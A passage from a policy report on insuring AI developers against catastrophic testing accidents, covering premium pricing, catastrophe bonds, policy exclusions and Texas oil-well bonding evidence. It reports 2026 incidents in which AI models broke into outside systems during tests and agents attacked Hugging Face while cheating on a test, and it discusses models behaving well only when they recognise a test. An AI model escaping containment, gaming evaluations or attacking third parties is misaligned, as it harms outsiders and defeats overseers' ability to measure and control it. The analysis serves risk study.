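A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at US insurers to price flood, hurricane and fire damage to houses. In some cases, two modelling firms both put the annual chance of damage at 1%. In others, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher when both firms gave the range, and 30% higher when they disagreed, than when both said 1%.

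Some of that increase may be arithmetic, because the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which is 25% more than 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tested for this and still found a significant effect. But their accepted manuscript uses $1,125 as the average expected loss, when the average of $500 and $2,000 is $1,250, so the test does not fully remove the problem. The experiment also involved milder ambiguity than AI does, because the two modelling firms' estimates differed by a factor of four, whereas the estimates from thirty clean developer-years differ by a factor of six even if everyone accepts the record.

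Loadings can also compound. If an actuary adds 25% for ambiguity without saying so, and the underwriter adds another 25%, the customer pays 56% extra. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that insurers ask actuaries to disclose their adjustments so that underwriters don't repeat them.

Reinsurers sometimes refuse to cover a risk at any price. Only 9% of the reinsurers surveyed replied, so the researchers also interviewed some of them. They found, preliminarily, that reinsurers would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. But reinsurers tended to refuse cover if they suspected that the customer knew something important that they did not, or if they could not tell how good their own information was. A developer that keeps its test results secret could therefore be refused cover rather than charged more.

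Based on the underwriters' answers, removing both kinds of doubt about a storage tank would cut the premium by $14,800, while testing a tank cost about $1,000. One test would not remove all the doubt, but it could pay for itself many times over. This supports Weil's view that developers could reduce the loading by being easier to evaluate, provided that the insurer could trust the results.

### When past years stop being a guide

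The calculation from thirty loss-free developer-years assumes that each developer-year is an independent trial and that the hazard stays constant, but neither assumption suits frontier AI.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses as one of six conditions for an insurable risk. If the six developers shared containment software, a flaw in it could expose them all in the same year, so for that kind of accident the record contains five loss-free years for the industry rather than thirty separate developer-years. The uniform-prior estimate rises to 1 ÷ 7, or 14%, and an insurer covering all six would owe $3 billion at once.

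Shared technology has already caused large losses elsewhere. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* describes an outage at a technology provider in November 2025 that cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. It also reports a warning that competing for higher scores on a narrow set of tests could make AI models more alike. Similar models are more likely to fail in the same way, so an insurer's total risk could grow even as the scores improved.

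The hazard also changes within the life of a policy. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors write that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, by the end of a one-year policy, the models it covers could handle tasks eight times as long as at the start. They conclude that insurers cannot enter this market in the usual way, by selling a little cover and expanding as claims data arrive, because the data will always be out of date.

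An insurer could allow for this by giving older years less weight. If it halved the weight of the record every four months, the thirty developer-years would count as about seven, and the uniform-prior estimate would rise from 3.1% to about 11%. The expected loss would rise from $16 million to $56 million even though nothing had gone wrong. The halving rate is a guess, and the hazard could also fall. Developers that improved containment after July 2026 may be safer than their records suggest.

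Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* describes continuous monitoring as a possible substitute for the missing loss history. The insurer would receive records of what an AI system did, how often safeguards blocked it and how often people intervened. It could then reprice the policy when the number of blocked escape attempts rose, instead of waiting for the annual renewal. The insurer would still have to guess how many blocked attempts to expect for every disaster.

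### Terrorism and pandemic insurance

Trout looked at how insurers had coped with other catastrophes, including terrorism and pandemics. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars had not changed this. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, the largest insured loss up to that time. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and the ratio of premium to cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

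The government had to intervene before affordable terrorism cover returned. Firms that model the risk have since appeared, and there is some evidence that prices now vary between industries. Underwriters told Trout they have little confidence in the firms' models but think they are better than nothing.

COVID-19 produced a more mixed result. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics, because more deaths mean more claims, and they came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did much worse. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. Cyber insurers also lost money as criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home.

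Trout concludes from these cases that insurers do fairly well at pricing hazards they have recognised, even when unsure how likely they are ("known unknowns"), but fail badly on hazards they never imagined ("unknown unknowns"). He adds that governments and markets did not foresee 9/11 or the lockdowns either.

The distinction is useful but depends partly on hindsight. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 but misjudged how large an attack could be, and those that thought they had excluded pandemics also knew that pandemics were a risk. The cases better support the narrower conclusion that insurers do tolerably well with hazards they have modelled and badly with hazards they have left in their policies without examining.

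Steady profits are also weak evidence of good pricing, because an insurer that undercharges for a once-in-200-years disaster still has about a 90% chance of getting through twenty years without one. Trout acknowledges that policy limits and exclusions have protected insurers from the worst losses.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from ordinary policies that do not mention it, mostly with no extra premium. Insurers were giving terrorism cover away in much the same way in 2000, which is a reason to take such warnings seriously, although some people in the industry call them overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

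After July 2026, no insurer can say that it never imagined a model escaping from a test. On Trout's account, that recognition should make the hazard easier to price. But it could also make insurers less willing to cover it. When the "millennium bug" threatened to disable older computers in 2000, insurers worked extensively to exclude it from their policies, though they also pressed customers to fix their systems. Trout proposes that a mandate require insurers to search systematically for new threats, so that they unknowingly cover fewer hazards.

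### What the incidents of 2026 tell an insurer

The incidents of 2026 were near misses, which are far more common than disasters and can show how often the first steps of an accident occur. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate.

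Anthropic counted successful break-ins to outside systems across many ordinary test runs, while the institute counted a wider range of misbehaviour in a small set of safety tests. An insurer would have to decide which tests resemble a particular developer's work and what counts as an escape, and those decisions would affect the price much more than the choice of prior.

Near misses also don't directly measure how often an escape becomes a major accident. If developers have ten escapes a year between them and one escape in 1,000 becomes a major accident, the industry's annual chance of one is about 1%, rising to nearly 10% if the rate is one in 100. Ten harmless escapes are compatible with either rate.

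Public databases of AI incidents help even less. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four of them and found that recorded incidents and lawsuits grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he warns against treating these rates as estimates of insured losses, because they partly reflect wider use of AI and more reporting. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the recorded incidents mainly involve misinformation and the lawsuits mainly concern intellectual property. Incidents and lawsuits of these kinds are a poor guide to the losses an escaped model might cause.

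### Using test results in place of claims

If real accidents are too rare to estimate losses from, an insurer can simulate them. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors propose using performance test scores as "quasi-actuarial data", much as cyber insurers can learn from a staged break-in. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers already often base AI policies on simulations of how frequently a system makes mistakes.

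This works well for common errors. If a customer-service chatbot gives a wrong answer in 40 of 10,000 simulated conversations, and each error costs $500, the expected loss is $2 per conversation. The insurer can multiply that by the number of conversations the policyholder expects.

An insurer needs many simulated tests to show that escapes are rare. If it runs 1,000 without an escape, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is still 0.3% per test. For a developer that runs 5,000 real tests a year, that is consistent with 15 escapes a year. The insurer would need about 15,000 clean simulations to lower the bound to one escape a year, and it would have to repeat them for each new model.

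Most recent attempts to quantify AI losses concern products in use. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to turn an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and the customer's exposure into the loss figures an insurance contract needs. Eling recommends pricing from scenarios, with narrow cover and conservative limits. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort possible losses into six families for CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers.

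Their classification shows how early this work is. They put the Hugging Face attack in the same family as an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a nonexistent refund, because in both cases an AI system made a bad decision. But claims from refund disputes would be useless for pricing an attack by hundreds of agents. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors also describe an AI catastrophe that does about $100 billion of direct damage. This helps estimate the size of a loss, but setting a premium also requires a probability. The expected annual damage would be $100 million at a probability of 0.1% a year and $1 billion at 1%.

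Test results have another weakness that storm simulations do not share, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, a model might try to escape in 1% of real runs but recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well in those. In 10,000 test runs, the insurer would see about 10 attempts instead of 100, and would set the expected loss at a tenth of the right figure. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the right figure.

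Incidents during testing can also overstate the risk in ordinary work. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation, so they may have attacked real systems more readily than they otherwise would have. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on the test. An insurer can learn little about a model's skill from a score obtained by cheating, though the cheating is valuable evidence about its behaviour.

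Doubt of this kind could lead reinsurers like those interviewed in 1993 to refuse cover, because they could not tell how good the information was. An insurer could reduce the doubt by comparing test results with logs of the model's everyday work inside the company, where it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. An established firm could supply years of such logs, while an entrant might have only a few months.

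## How much cover AI developers can buy

Despite these doubts, a few insurers sell AI cover in small amounts. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried in October 2026. A developer can get more cover than any one insurer offers if several insurers each take part of the risk. At $50 million each, though, it would need ten insurers to reach $500 million and forty to reach the $2 billion that Trout proposes requiring.

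### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times article summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The article reported that insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover for AI risks, so OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance, drawing on roughly $60 billion from its investors. Its cover amounted to 0.5% of that sum. These figures come from unnamed sources and are a year old, so OpenAI's cover may have changed.

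A year before it published the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times the size of OpenAI's cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that, according to the prospectus, insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. Anthropic has also given indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses) with no upper limit, and it faces rising costs for directors-and-officers insurance, which protects a company's leaders from personal liability.

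In a passage of its prospectus quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the money or skill to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes another passage, which calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving". Anthropic added that it might be unable to buy some cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

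A prospectus is fairly weak evidence about the market, because companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic's warnings show that it expects a gap in its cover, but not how large the gap is.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in the market, and his claim about how much cover developers would buy means little without a price.

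His account also seems to conflict with Flo and Rudolf's view that frontier developers mostly don't need outside insurance. Developers may want it for reasons other than paying claims, though. The Journal reported that insurers sell policies to the major AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and put money behind its judgement. A developer about to go public might value that even if it could easily pay the claims itself.

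### Why the limits are so low

Insurers have enough money to write much larger policies. Trout puts the surplus of US property and casualty insurers (assets minus what they owe) at about $1.1 trillion. A $2 billion policy would put less than 0.2% of that at risk. Airlines and nuclear operators already hold policies with limits in the low billions. AI cover is therefore scarce because insurers are unwilling to risk more on a hazard they do not understand and on losses that might all occur at once.

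Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model causing thousands of businesses to claim at once.

A testing accident is closer to the single-company loss, because it starts with one developer. But if escaped agents broke into hundreds of companies, an insurer might receive claims from both the developer and the victims, who would claim under their own cyber policies. An insurer that already covers many potential victims has a reason to offer the developer little cover.

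Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects that several specialist insurers would compete for the business if the law required limits of about $100 million and allowed many exclusions. A few might still offer limits of a few hundred million dollars, for premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market would probably fail at limits much above $500 million.

OpenAI's $300 million and Kalinich's estimate are both consistent with this, but they are only rough evidence for it. Kalinich was describing a loss that insurers could survive, which may be more than they would agree to cover.

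Trout also gives typical rates for two established kinds of policy: ordinary cyber insurance and technology errors and omissions insurance, which mainly covers a technology company when its product or service fails a customer. The table applies all three sets of rates to a $300 million limit.

| Type of cover | Rate on line | Annual premium for a $300 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $150,000 to $1.5 million |
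| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $900,000 to $9 million |
| Frontier AI, as Trout expects | 6% to 10% | $18 million to $30 million |

The cheapest frontier AI cover would cost twice as much as the most expensive technology errors cover. The gap with the usual rates for cyber insurance is even larger, but Trout notes that very large and complex customers occasionally pay about ten times those rates, or up to 5%. That is probably the fairer comparison, since frontier developers are customers of this kind.

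The AI rates are not quotes for actual policies. Trout collected them before the July 2026 incidents, which may have made insurers more cautious.

### How exclusions reduce existing cover

Developers also hold ordinary business policies, most of which were written without AI in mind. When a policy's wording is ambiguous, US courts tend to side with the policyholder. Insurers can avoid such disputes by explicitly excluding AI.

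Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business for injuring people, damaging property, or causing harm such as defamation in its advertising. Form CG 40 47 excludes generative AI claims for both bodily injury and advertising injury. Form CG 40 48 excludes them only for personal and advertising injury, so claims for physical harm remain insured.

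Some insurers have proposed their own AI exclusions. Aicentral reports that WR Berkley wanted to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would extend to products that merely contain it. AIG, another large insurer, told regulators it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately. Its spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that AIG automatically adopts Verisk's standard forms, as many insurers do.

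By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, or about 48 per state, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of different exclusions is probably much smaller, because an insurer that operates nationally has to file the same wording in many states. An insurer that has filed an exclusion may also choose not to use it. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, and argues that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, which insurers could apply to AI claims too.

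Small differences in wording can decide whether an exclusion applies. An exclusion of claims "for" a particular loss is narrower than an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI-generated output. If a model wrote code during a test and that code damaged a stranger's server, an insurer could argue that the whole claim arose out of the model's output.

Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents, which would matter more for testing accidents because agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions. In October it wrote to leading insurers that they would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has an interest in broad cover, but it accepted that AI agents create some new risks.

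The new exclusions may change little for catastrophes. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies also limit the payment for any one error. A developer with $300 million of total cover and a $50 million limit per claim would receive at most $50 million for a single containment failure, even if it led to fifty lawsuits.

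### Whether any policy covers testing

Insurers and brokers describe AI policies almost entirely as cover for products in use. Munich Re's policy covers errors by AI models. Its subsidiary HSB launched a policy in March for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI. One of HSB's examples is a chatbot that produces an installation guide that leads to water damage. None of these descriptions explicitly includes or excludes harm from training or internal testing.

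Bloomberg Law reports some policy terms that would make a claim difficult. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A prototype that did not exist when the policy began would not have been scheduled, and breaking into another company during a test would fall outside the declared purpose. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the insured cannot explain, which arguably describes every frontier model.

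One policy defines AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives" to make predictions or decisions. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff set the objective of passing a test, but the agents chose to pursue it by attacking a real company. An insurer and a developer could disagree about whether the agents fit the definition.

The older kinds of policy also fit testing accidents poorly. According to Trout, general liability insurance might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone or damaged property, but the July incidents involved stolen credentials and private data, and no physical product. The closest match to those incidents is cover under some cyber policies, which he thinks might pay if a negligently built agent created a security weakness or made a data breach worse. He describes such cover as unusual.

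A developer might win a claim under a policy that does not mention testing, because courts tend to favour policyholders, but victims would then be relying on the outcome of a lawsuit between the developer and its insurer. A mandate meant to cover internal development would have to name training and testing, and stop insurers from excluding them or limiting cover to listed models. Insurers do not seem to sell such cover separately, so nobody knows what it would cost.

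### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed raising the money from investors instead of insurers. They would adapt the catastrophe bond, a security whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Reinsurers already use these bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes.

Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover for three years through a catastrophe bond. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to issue the bond. Investors buy the bond for $500 million, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like a premium. If there is no catastrophe, the investors get their $500 million back after three years. If there is one, the vehicle pays out some or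 all of the collateral, and the investors lose that money.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year. Investors would want a coupon that covers this loss plus four to six times as much again for taking on an unfamiliar risk, or 10% to 14% in total. On $500 million of collateral, the developer would pay $50 million to $70 million a year against an expected loss of $10 million. The coupon depends heavily on the 2% assumption, and an expected loss of 4% would raise it to between 20% and 28%.

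Even the lower range is above the 6% to 10% that Trout expects from insurers. Bonds are expensive partly because the vehicle holds a dollar for every dollar of cover, while an insurer holds less. In return, victims don't have to worry that the money will be missing.

The hardest part to design is the trigger, the event that releases the money. If the trigger is a court award against the developer, the payment would closely match the harm, but the award might take years, perhaps longer than the bond lasts. A "parametric" trigger depends on something measurable, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. The money would arrive quickly, but the amount might not match the damage.

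If the bond paid out whenever a model broke into dozens of outside servers, for example, the Hugging Face attack might have released $500 million for an incident with no reported damage, while a much worse accident on a single server would have released nothing. Investors would also need independent access to the developer's records.

A third option is to pay out once AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which money goes into escrow when a measured event occurs and a court later decides whether to release it.

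Reti and Weil also want the bonds to reward safety. Each developer would pay a basic coupon plus a surcharge that depends on an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" of its safety practices. If the surcharge ranged from nothing to 4%, the safest developer would pay $20 million a year less on a $500 million bond than the most dangerous. But building the index would require measuring the same differences between developers that insurers struggle to measure. They would require developers to publish risk data and accept outside audits, which would help with this.

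They estimate the market's initial size from what developers might pay. If five large developers each spent about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. All five would share this collateral, so one accident could use it up. They think regulation and growing confidence might expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That would still be less than the $10 billion needed to give each of the five developers $2 billion of cover.

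It is unclear how many investors would want these bonds. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI disaster would probably also drive down the AI shares that many investors own. Reti and Weil reply that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks. They add that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally suggest that investors did not understand the trigger or did not trust the index.

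### When the law requires cover that nobody sells

Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of their licence. A law requiring developers to buy bonds or insurance does not guarantee that anyone will sell them that cover, unless it also compels someone to do so.

Suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover for internal development, with no exceptions, but the market offers only $500 million and the government does not step in. No developer could then legally train a frontier model. Trout calls a complete halt for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory" in the effort to make AI safe. Weil's view that a company priced out by its own dangerous practices shows "the system working" would not apply here, because careful developers would have to stop along with careless ones. People who want frontier development to stop might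 welcome the halt, but it would last only until insurers offered enough cover.

A government facing such a halt would come under great pressure to allow exceptions. The most obvious would let a developer post its own assets instead of buying insurance. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. The required $2 billion would be about 1.5% of that. On 18 November, Anthropic announced a sale of about 956 million new shares at $83 each, worth about $79 billion before fees. For an entrant with a budget of $200 million a year, $2 billion is ten years' spending.

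If a developer posts assets, the law would have to make it put the $2 billion in a separate account that its other creditors could not reach. Otherwise, a catastrophic accident could drive away customers and leave victims competing with suppliers for the remaining cash. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that the company's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. Setting aside the $2 billion would cost Anthropic little, because it already keeps far more than that in cash and short-term investments.

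Such an exemption would make the mandate resemble the minimum asset requirement that Shavell studied. The established firm would still have its own money at risk, and victims would have $2 billion to claim against. But no insurer would inspect the firm's test environments or charge it more for running them badly. The entrant could neither buy the cover nor post the assets, so it would be shut out however safe its work was.

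Under the earlier example's limit of 5% of each developer's budget, insurers could supply the entrant's $10 million of cover if they were willing to cover testing at all. The established firm probably could not buy its $1 billion of cover, but it could easily post that amount itself. Both could then keep working, but only the entrant would have an outside insurer checking what it did.

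## What compulsory insurance did to small firms in other industries

In 2002, Texas made small oil and gas producers find financial backing that most had managed without, which left them with a choice much like that entrant's. An economist has measured the effects, so Texas provides the best evidence on how a mandate affects small firms. The statistical evidence on underground fuel tanks is also good, but it covers a narrower question. For nuclear power, rocket launches and self-driving car tests, the evidence is mostly the rules and the history of the companies that worked under them.

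### Texas oil and gas producers

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing may leak methane and contaminate groundwater unless its operator seals ("plugs") it. Texas has required operators to plug these wells since the 1920s, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 2020*, but a small company could escape the cost by going out of business, leaving the state with an "orphan" well.

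To prevent this, Texas required operators to post a surety bond, which is a financial firm's promise to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the operator fails to do the work. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the firm can then try to recover the money from the operator. The bond was $25,000 for an operator with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for one with up to 99, and $250,000 for one with more.

Until 2001, an operator with an acceptable record could pay the state $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and others could pay 3% of the bond's value. A law passed that year raised these fees to $1,000 and 12.5%, and limited the $1,000 option to times when regulators found that bonds were not available at a reasonable price.

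For an operator with a few wells, the annual cost of avoiding the bond therefore rose from $100 or $750 to as much as $3,125. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that a fifth of Texas producers had revenue of less than about $26,600 a year in 2010 dollars. The higher fee would have been at least 12% of their revenue. The largest producer had revenue of about $2.3 billion, of which the same 12.5% fee on its $250,000 bond would have been roughly 0.001%. The bond rose so slowly with the number of wells that it worked much like a flat limit.

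Judson Boomhower, an economist at the University of California San Diego, used the rule's staggered start to measure its effects. Every operator renews its licence once a year, in a month that the regulator assigns. The rule applied to each operator from its first renewal after the start of March 2002, so for a year some firms needed a bond while otherwise similar firms did not yet. Boomhower found no sign that firms with different renewal months differed in output or number of leases.

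The table gives the share of firms in each size group that left the industry, in years running from March to February.

| Size of firm by output | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

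More than a quarter of the smallest firms left in a single year, while the largest were unaffected. In Boomhower's main estimates, the rule change raised the overall exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal level of about 10%. A comparison with Louisiana, which did not change its rule, gives 7.5 points, so a national shock such as a fall in the oil price is unlikely to explain the result. Exit rates then fell below their earlier level, so some of the firms that left in 2002 would probably have left within a few years anyway.

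The effect on entry is much less clear, because Boomhower's appendix plots the number of new firms each month but does not estimate how the rule changed it. The Texas case therefore provides strong evidence that a mandate can drive small firms out, but little evidence on whether it deters new ones.

### What happened to the oil and to the pollution

Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed also produced about 5% less once the bond applied to them. Output did not measurably drop at licence renewal in the three years before or after.

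Most of this production moved to other companies. The smallest 60% of firms transferred 15.6% of their leases to other operators in 2002, compared with 9% in a normal year. The increase was larger for their best leases, from 3.9% to 12.8%. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the main study, reports that the larger firms that took over most of the production had better environmental records. Some of the production that disappeared came from high-cost wells, which may have done more harm than they were worth.

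Pollution fell sharply after the rule took effect. Departing firms left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison. The blowout figure is the weakest of the three because he could not reliably match many blowouts to companies and had to use statewide totals from before and after the law passed.

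Boomhower also estimated that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater. At that figure, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would prevent about $19 million of damage a year. The estimate rests on many assumptions, and he advises caution with it.

Whether the exits were harmful or beneficial depends on which firms left. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that bond issuers set prices based on a driller's ability to pay for cleanup and its safety history, and that the drillers that left the market were the small ones with the worst environmental records. On this evidence, much of what the departing firms lost was a subsidy rather than a fair chance to compete.

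At the time, however, a trade association complained that the bond market could not cope with so much new business, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements*. Operators had tied up hundreds of millions of dollars in letters of credit and in bonds that required collateral, and the association said that some with good environmental records were about to go out of business. A state regulator, Tony Garza, answered that operators with security already produced 95% of the state's oil, though they made up only about half of its 7,161 active operators. The 116 that had asked for an exception produced 0.14% of the oil.

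Both accounts could be true, since even with average results as good as Boomhower's, a careful operator could have failed to find a bond in time. The association objected to the timetable, not to compulsory cover itself. It wanted the three years it said legislators had intended, so that bond sellers could expand, and it accused the regulator of squeezing nearly everything into one year.

The House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003) describes a later bill to make the cheaper options easier to use again. Its supporters said that bond prices had risen after the attacks of September 2001, and that bureaucratic obstacles had kept all but a handful of operators from using the $1,000 option. They also objected that a company with 100 wells had to post the same $250,000 as one with 1,000 wells. Opponents replied that an operator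 might pay less than $1,000 a year, which would not cover a quarter of the cost of plugging one well. Two of the state's oil regulators testified for the bill, but their chairman testified against it.

### Selling the liability to a smaller company

The improvement did not solve the problem of orphan wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) put their number at nearly 8,900 in May 2025, and according to Oil & Gas Watch it had passed 12,000 by April 2026. Bonds were too small to pay for much of the plugging. A $250,000 bond covering 100 wells provides $2,500 per well, but plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

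Large companies also pass old wells to small ones. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. About 8% changed hands in a typical year, and wells with little revenue left tended to go to companies with little revenue. Five years after a transfer, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not changed hands. Some buyers may be able to run an old well more cheaply, but a seller can also use the sale to get rid of a cleanup bill that the buyer will never be able to pay.

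AI developers could do something similar. If a mandate applied only to companies above a certain size, an established firm could hand its most dangerous tests to a small contractor, which would fall outside the rule and have few assets for a victim to claim. Developers already use outside firms for testing, as Anthropic did with Irregular. To cover small contractors, a mandate would have to apply based on the work a firm does rather than its size. On a related point, Armitage argued on a Resources for the Future podcast that operators should have to provide adequate security from the start of a well's life.

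Raising the required amount also has drawbacks. In *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, Arscott (2025) testified for New Mexico's independent producers against a state proposal to require $150,000 for every idle or low-producing well. He said the only realistic option for some operators is to deposit the whole sum in cash, which costs them 10% or more a year in lost returns, and they still have to pay for the plugging later. He quoted Boomhower's own warning that a bond requirement "can inefficiently exclude some firms" because a bond's price includes more than the expected loss.

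Arscott also showed that a threshold can sharply increase the required security after a small change. Under the proposal, a company whose idle and low-producing wells made up more than 15% of its total would have to post $150,000 for every well it operated. In his example, a company with ten wells, one of them idle, needs $400,000 of security. If one more well becomes a low producer, the requirement rises to $1.5 million, though the other eight are as productive and as safe as before.

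### How far Texas resembles frontier AI

Texas had more than 8,000 oil and gas producers, so several hundred could leave without much effect on competition. There are so few frontier AI developers that losing one or two entrants might matter a great deal. The wells also changed hands easily. If an AI entrant closed, a larger rival might hire its staff and buy its computers, but the market would still lose an independent competitor.

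The hazard was also far easier to price. Every well eventually has to be plugged, and the state had plugged thousands and knew roughly what it cost. One operator's failure to plug a well did not make another's more likely. Bond sellers could therefore check an operator's record and accounts, and spread the risk over many customers. None of this is yet true of accidents during AI testing.

It is also unclear whether the smallest AI developers are the most dangerous. In Boomhower's model, bankruptcy protection lets small producers outbid larger, better-equipped ones for wells because they can ignore part of the damage they cause. A small AI developer might have a similar advantage, but the known testing accidents of 2026 happened at some of the largest developers. Small Texas drillers broke the rules more often than large ones, but nobody has shown that small AI developers do.

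The bankruptcy finding transfers best to AI. Small firms behaved as the judgment-proof argument predicts until someone else had to guarantee their debts. A $25,000 bond was enough to change their behaviour, even though it was much smaller than the possible damage.

### Underground fuel tanks

The Texas study cannot separate the effect of having to find a backer from the effect of the price the backer charged. A study of leaking fuel tanks comes closer to isolating the effect of price.

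Most underground fuel tanks in the United States are at filling stations, many of which are small businesses. Federal rules generally require a station's owner to show that it could pay at least $1 million for a leak. Many states made this easy by running assurance funds, which pay for cleanups. Private insurers usually charge more for a dangerous tank, but these funds do not. More than 30 states had such funds at the time of a research summary written for the Cato Institute.

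Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of records on individual facilities to study what happens when a state closes its fund and owners have to buy private insurance. The frequency of leaks fell by more than 20%. In Michigan, this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved close to $400 million in cleanup costs at an average of $125,000 per leak.

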